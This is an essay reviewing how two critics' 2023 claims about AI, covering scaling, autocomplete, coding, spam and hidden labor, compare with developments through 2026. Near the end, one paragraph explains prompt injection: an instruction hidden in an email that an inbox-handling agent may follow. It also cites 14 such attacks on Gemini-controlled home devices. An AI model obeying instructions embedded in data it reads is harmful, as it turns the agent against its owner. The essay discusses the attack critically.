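Some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. In *Time*, Yudkowsky called for governments to be willing to bomb data centers that break a ban on large AI projects, a proposal unlikely to promote the industry. His institute depends on donations, so he does have a smaller interest in alarm, as Castor and Gerard have in ridicule. People can also profit from reassurance. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who argue against predictions of catastrophe in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), run Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate work.

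The warnings are also older than the companies. Castor and Gerard themselves trace them to the 1920 robot play *R.U.R.* and to *Frankenstein*. So marketers didn't invent the fear, though they can still use it.

Warning about its own product can hurt a company's business. On 12 June 2026, three days after the Mythos-class release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off sale until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the resulting arrangements as licensing in practice. It would be too simple to say that Anthropic's warnings caused this, but government restrictions are a foreseeable result of telling the government that a model is dangerous.

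Castor and Gerard might fairly answer that Altman asked for licensing in 2023. So far it has worked badly as protection from competition, since it began by stopping a market leader from selling its best products. It could still protect large companies if smaller ones later have to meet the same demands with fewer lawyers.

Fear may still raise a company's valuation, as Marcus suggests when he notes that Anthropic's jumped after the Mythos announcement. Longterm Wiki puts the company at $350 billion in January 2026, and it was worth about $1.3 trillion when it listed in November. But its sales grew even faster. Investors were paying roughly $39 for each dollar of annualized revenue in January and $16 in November, so there is no sign that they paid a growing premium for fear. If fear helped, it probably did so by bringing in customers. A bank that reads that an AI can break into its systems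 has a good reason to buy the same AI to check its defenses.

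## How have the authors' claims about what AI can do held up?

Castor and Gerard wrote their two essays in 2023, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-4. At least five of their claims about the technology were specific enough to compare with what happened next.

| Claim in 2023 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is only scaled-up autocomplete | Describes how it produces text, but badly misjudged what that could achieve |
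| More data will not make it think like a person | Untestable as worded; wrong if it meant that hard intellectual work would stay out of reach |
| The technology is running out of steam | Wrong |
| LLMs are mainly for spam | Right that there is a lot of spam, wrong that it is the main use |
| Hidden human labor does much of the work | Right about training, wrong about chatbots' answers |

### "Running out of steam"

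This claim was Castor and Gerard's clearest failure, and they based it mainly on OpenAI's releases. The company had taken nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which Castor and Gerard called "eight instances of GPT-3 in a trenchcoat". The joke refers to a rumor, which OpenAI never confirmed, that GPT-4 contained several networks and sent each piece of text through only a few of them. Engineers use that design because it makes a large model cheaper to run, so its use was poor evidence that they were stuck.

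AI models have improved greatly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) that the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Fable used software tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

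Gerard's view had hardly changed by July 2026. In The Tech Report's podcast interview *The rising cost of AI is reaching tipping point* (2026), he said that LLMs were at the top of their S-curve, the point where a technology's progress flattens out. His evidence was a graph that OpenAI had published in 2024 with its o1 model, in which steady gains took exponentially more computing. That is a fair reading of the graph, but a curve like that has no top. If every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points, progress gets more expensive but continues for as long as developers can find more computing or use it more efficiently. Gerard also said he didn't think OpenAI had ever released o1, but the company had released a preview in September 2024 and the full model that December.

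He also dismissed AI companies' benchmark scores as marketing, because the companies often pay for the tests or see them early. That is a good reason to want independent testing, which Artificial Analysis does. It reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a refined version of the same exam.

### Autocomplete that proves theorems

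Two months after that interview, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could ever reach infinite speed. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work.

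A computer has checked the proof, and it would have rejected one that was only plausible. This matters for the autocomplete claim because Castor and Gerard wrote that ChatGPT has no idea of truth or falsity and makes up whatever is "structurally plausible". The agents may well have produced thousands of false steps, but they ended up with a correct proof of something that no mathematician had managed to settle. They still generated text one token at a time, as any autocomplete does, but knowing that turned out to be very little help in predicting the limits of what they could do.

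The 3SUM problem in computer science is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best known methods took about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had long assumed that nobody could get the exponent below 2. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the assumption with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. For a million numbers, the new exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, so the result matters almost entirely for theory.

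The claim about data is harder to judge. Castor and Gerard were answering Sam Altman, who by their summary expected existing systems to reach human-level AI if developers made them bigger and gave them more data. Developers have since also trained models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and let them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. So nobody knows whether more data alone would have been enough, and Castor and Gerard may have been right to doubt it. But anyone who concluded from the essay that these programs would stay at what they called the "extremely unreliable chatbot level" was badly misled.

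Gerard still says that "the bots don't think." There is no agreed test for that, and the two proofs are correct either way.

### Does the code work?

Castor and Gerard were more positive about AI for programming. In June 2023 they wrote that code from GitHub's assistant, Copilot, "frequently works!", though it could contain security holes and passages copied from other people's programs. In their September essay, they called a few AI systems "genuinely useful" and repeated good reports of Copilot from GitHub and from coders they knew. But they also noted that Google had forbidden its own programmers to use its chatbot, Bard, for internal code.

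Three years later, AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). But a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes, and the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) looks at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the ones they were given, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI was assessing its own agents, but a company making up numbers to impress customers would probably not publish a 25% success rate for one kind of programming.

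Gerard seems to have become harsher about AI code as the tools have improved. He told The Tech Report that it is "notoriously fragile and buggy", and argued that if coding agents worked as well as their promoters say, customers wouldn't be asking whether they were worth the money. That doesn't follow, because businesses ask this about many things that work. He granted that chatbots are convenient, since the same program can translate a document, transcribe a recording and read a scanned page.

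Gerard also cited a study in which programmers were 19% slower with AI, and said that no one had done another one since. The research group METR ran that study in early 2025, giving real tasks to 16 experienced developers. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, so Gerard is right to distrust programmers' impressions. But there have been other studies, including one that would have helped his case. The page for *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, a February 2026 podcast episode on which he was a guest, links to a post that describes an Anthropic experiment as showing that coding bots "don't even speed you up". METR also ran a follow-up, and said in February 2026 that developers were probably faster with AI by then, but that the data was hard to trust because many had refused to do tasks without it.

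### Spam and hidden workers

Castor and Gerard wrote that people used LLMs "overwhelmingly" to make spam, such as junk web pages, Kindle books, fake Amazon reviews and scam phone calls in cloned voices. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had received so many machine-written stories that it closed to submissions. These were real problems, but the essay gives no figures for other uses of LLMs, so it couldn't show that spam outweighed them. By 2026, businesses were spending far more on AI than the sale of junk text could explain.

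Gerard and Castor's account of hidden labor has held up better. People in Kenya and elsewhere label data and write example answers for low pay, many of them through Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. One Kenyan worker told New York magazine that he used ChatGPT to finish tasks faster, including one that involved rating another chatbot. Some companies had people do the work itself. Facebook's assistant M passed more than 70% of its queries to humans, and the start-up Kaedim paid people $1 to $4 per 3-D model for work it credited to machine learning.

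The essay then went further and said that many "AI" systems were a fancier version of the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. That was true of Kaedim and is wrong about chatbots. Human workers shape a chatbot's training, but nobody sits behind it writing the answers. Gerard himself told The Tech Report that he knows people who run models on their own computers, where there is no room for a hidden worker. (He calls these models a "nerd toy".)

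### Failures that haven't gone away

The two lawyers in the June 2023 essay had filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Others have since done the same. In June 2025 the High Court in London examined papers from a lawsuit against Qatar National Bank. The papers cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had done the research partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had filed it without checking it.

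Spam has also persisted. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for security reports, because people were flooding the project with worthless ones written by AI.

Castor and Gerard's advice to "always put functionality first" has held up best. They took the idea from a 2022 paper, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, and meant that people should test whether a system works before they debate the ethics of using it. A shopkeeper would learn more from a trial in a real shop than from any exam score, and the Wall Street Journal held such a trial in December 2025, when it let Claude run a snack business in its newsroom for several weeks. According to the summaries linked from *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, Claude gave away a PlayStation, ordered a live fish and lost hundreds of dollars.

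Gerard's best technical criticism in 2026 was about agents. In *Hater Season*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast Better Offline, he discussed OpenClaw, a program that lets a chatbot handle its owner's email and calendar. A chatbot can't reliably separate instructions from data, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email and the agent may follow it, which is called prompt injection. Gerard cited researchers who had demonstrated 14 such attacks on Google's Gemini when it was connected to home devices. Nobody has proved the podcast's claim that the problem is unsolvable, but the problem is a very good reason to keep an agent away from an inbox. The Navier–Stokes agents had a different task, where the final answer could be checked and there was no hostile email to read.

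### Counting failures

A collection of failures shows that they happen, but not how often. A critic who published one genuine failure every weekday would have about 260 a year whether the software failed one time in ten or one in a million, as long as enough people used it. A company's list of successes has the same weakness because it leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI's 46% is more informative than either list because it counts both successes and failures.

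Some failures are also less serious than they look. In 2024 Google's AI search told users to eat at least one small rock a day, advice taken from a satirical article. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that people who typed in the question already knew the answer and wanted a stupid reply to share, so the stupid reply was in a sense the correct one. Sarkar doesn't object to the public or the press enjoying these answers, but warns that researchers who present such jokes as evidence risk making real harms look frivolous. The paper doesn't discuss Pivot to AI.

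Castor and Gerard's main examples from 2023 hold up against this objection. The lawyers wanted real cases, and the people who got damaging advice from the National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot wanted help. Gerard's July 2026 complaint that models could count the Rs in "strawberry" but not in "blueberry" is much closer to what Sarkar had in mind.

Gerard predicted that the AI business would "go down" at some point in 2027, so his forecast can't be scored yet, and he admitted that it was "very squishy". He also told The Tech Report that everyone should read the work of Ed Zitron, the host of Better Offline. Two articles criticize Zitron, though neither is about Gerard. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, goes through Zitron's predictions and finds nearly all of them wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", and the next year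 its revenue rose 22% to $201 billion. Piper, in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, objects that Zitron doubts so many things at once that nobody can sort the plausible doubts from the rest.

### Does the mockery help?

In 2023, Castor and Gerard cited the technology writer Anil Dash with approval for observing that venture capitalists were breaking laws with AI as they had with crypto. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Dash agreed with the substance of almost every common criticism of AI, but complained that competing to phrase it scathingly had "done zero to slow down adoption". He was addressing AI's critics in general. Nobody can know that the effect was zero, because nobody can say how many people would be using AI if the critics had kept quiet. Gerard's readers may also be paying him for the jokes, whatever effect they have on adoption.

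The programmer Thomas Ptacek thinks the skeptics are wrong. Willison (2025) shared Ptacek's essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, which describes clever friends who regard AI as "the next iteration of NFT mania". (NFTs were tokens that crypto companies sold as proof of owning a digital picture.) Ptacek was writing about skeptics in general, but the description fits Castor and Gerard, who titled a section of their first essay "AI is the new NFT". Ptacek argued that LLMs already did some work better than the talented people who refused to use them, and that programmers had always been responsible for checking the code they accepted.

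Ptacek had also written that people who tried and failed to code with LLMs six months earlier weren't working the way serious users do. Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, a long and rude reply, asks why the enthusiasts had sounded exactly the same six months earlier, and why none of them would demonstrate the gains. It also grants that AI producing code at all is technically "very impressive". The enthusiasts' record is a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't prove them wrong this time. The same is true of Castor and Gerard, who have said since 2023 that the technology was fading. The demand for a demonstration was fair, and the proofs of autumn 2026 have met it, at least in mathematics.

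Criticism that names Gerard tends to be about his other work. In an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, TracingWoodgrains, a writer who used to take part in discussions close to LessWrong, accuses him of judging news sources on Wikipedia by whether he likes their politics. Gerard wrote of the Huffington Post on RationalWiki, a site that mocks pseudoscience, that "The truth is not in them," but defended it on Wikipedia as a perfectly normal news organization. The essay openly takes a side and doesn't test his claims about AI. Gerard declined to answer it, saying he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time.

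The essay also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote to Gerard about a RationalWiki article on cold fusion that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen." By that standard, Castor and Gerard had earned their jokes about the lawyers, since they linked to the judge's order, but not their joke about the trenchcoat.
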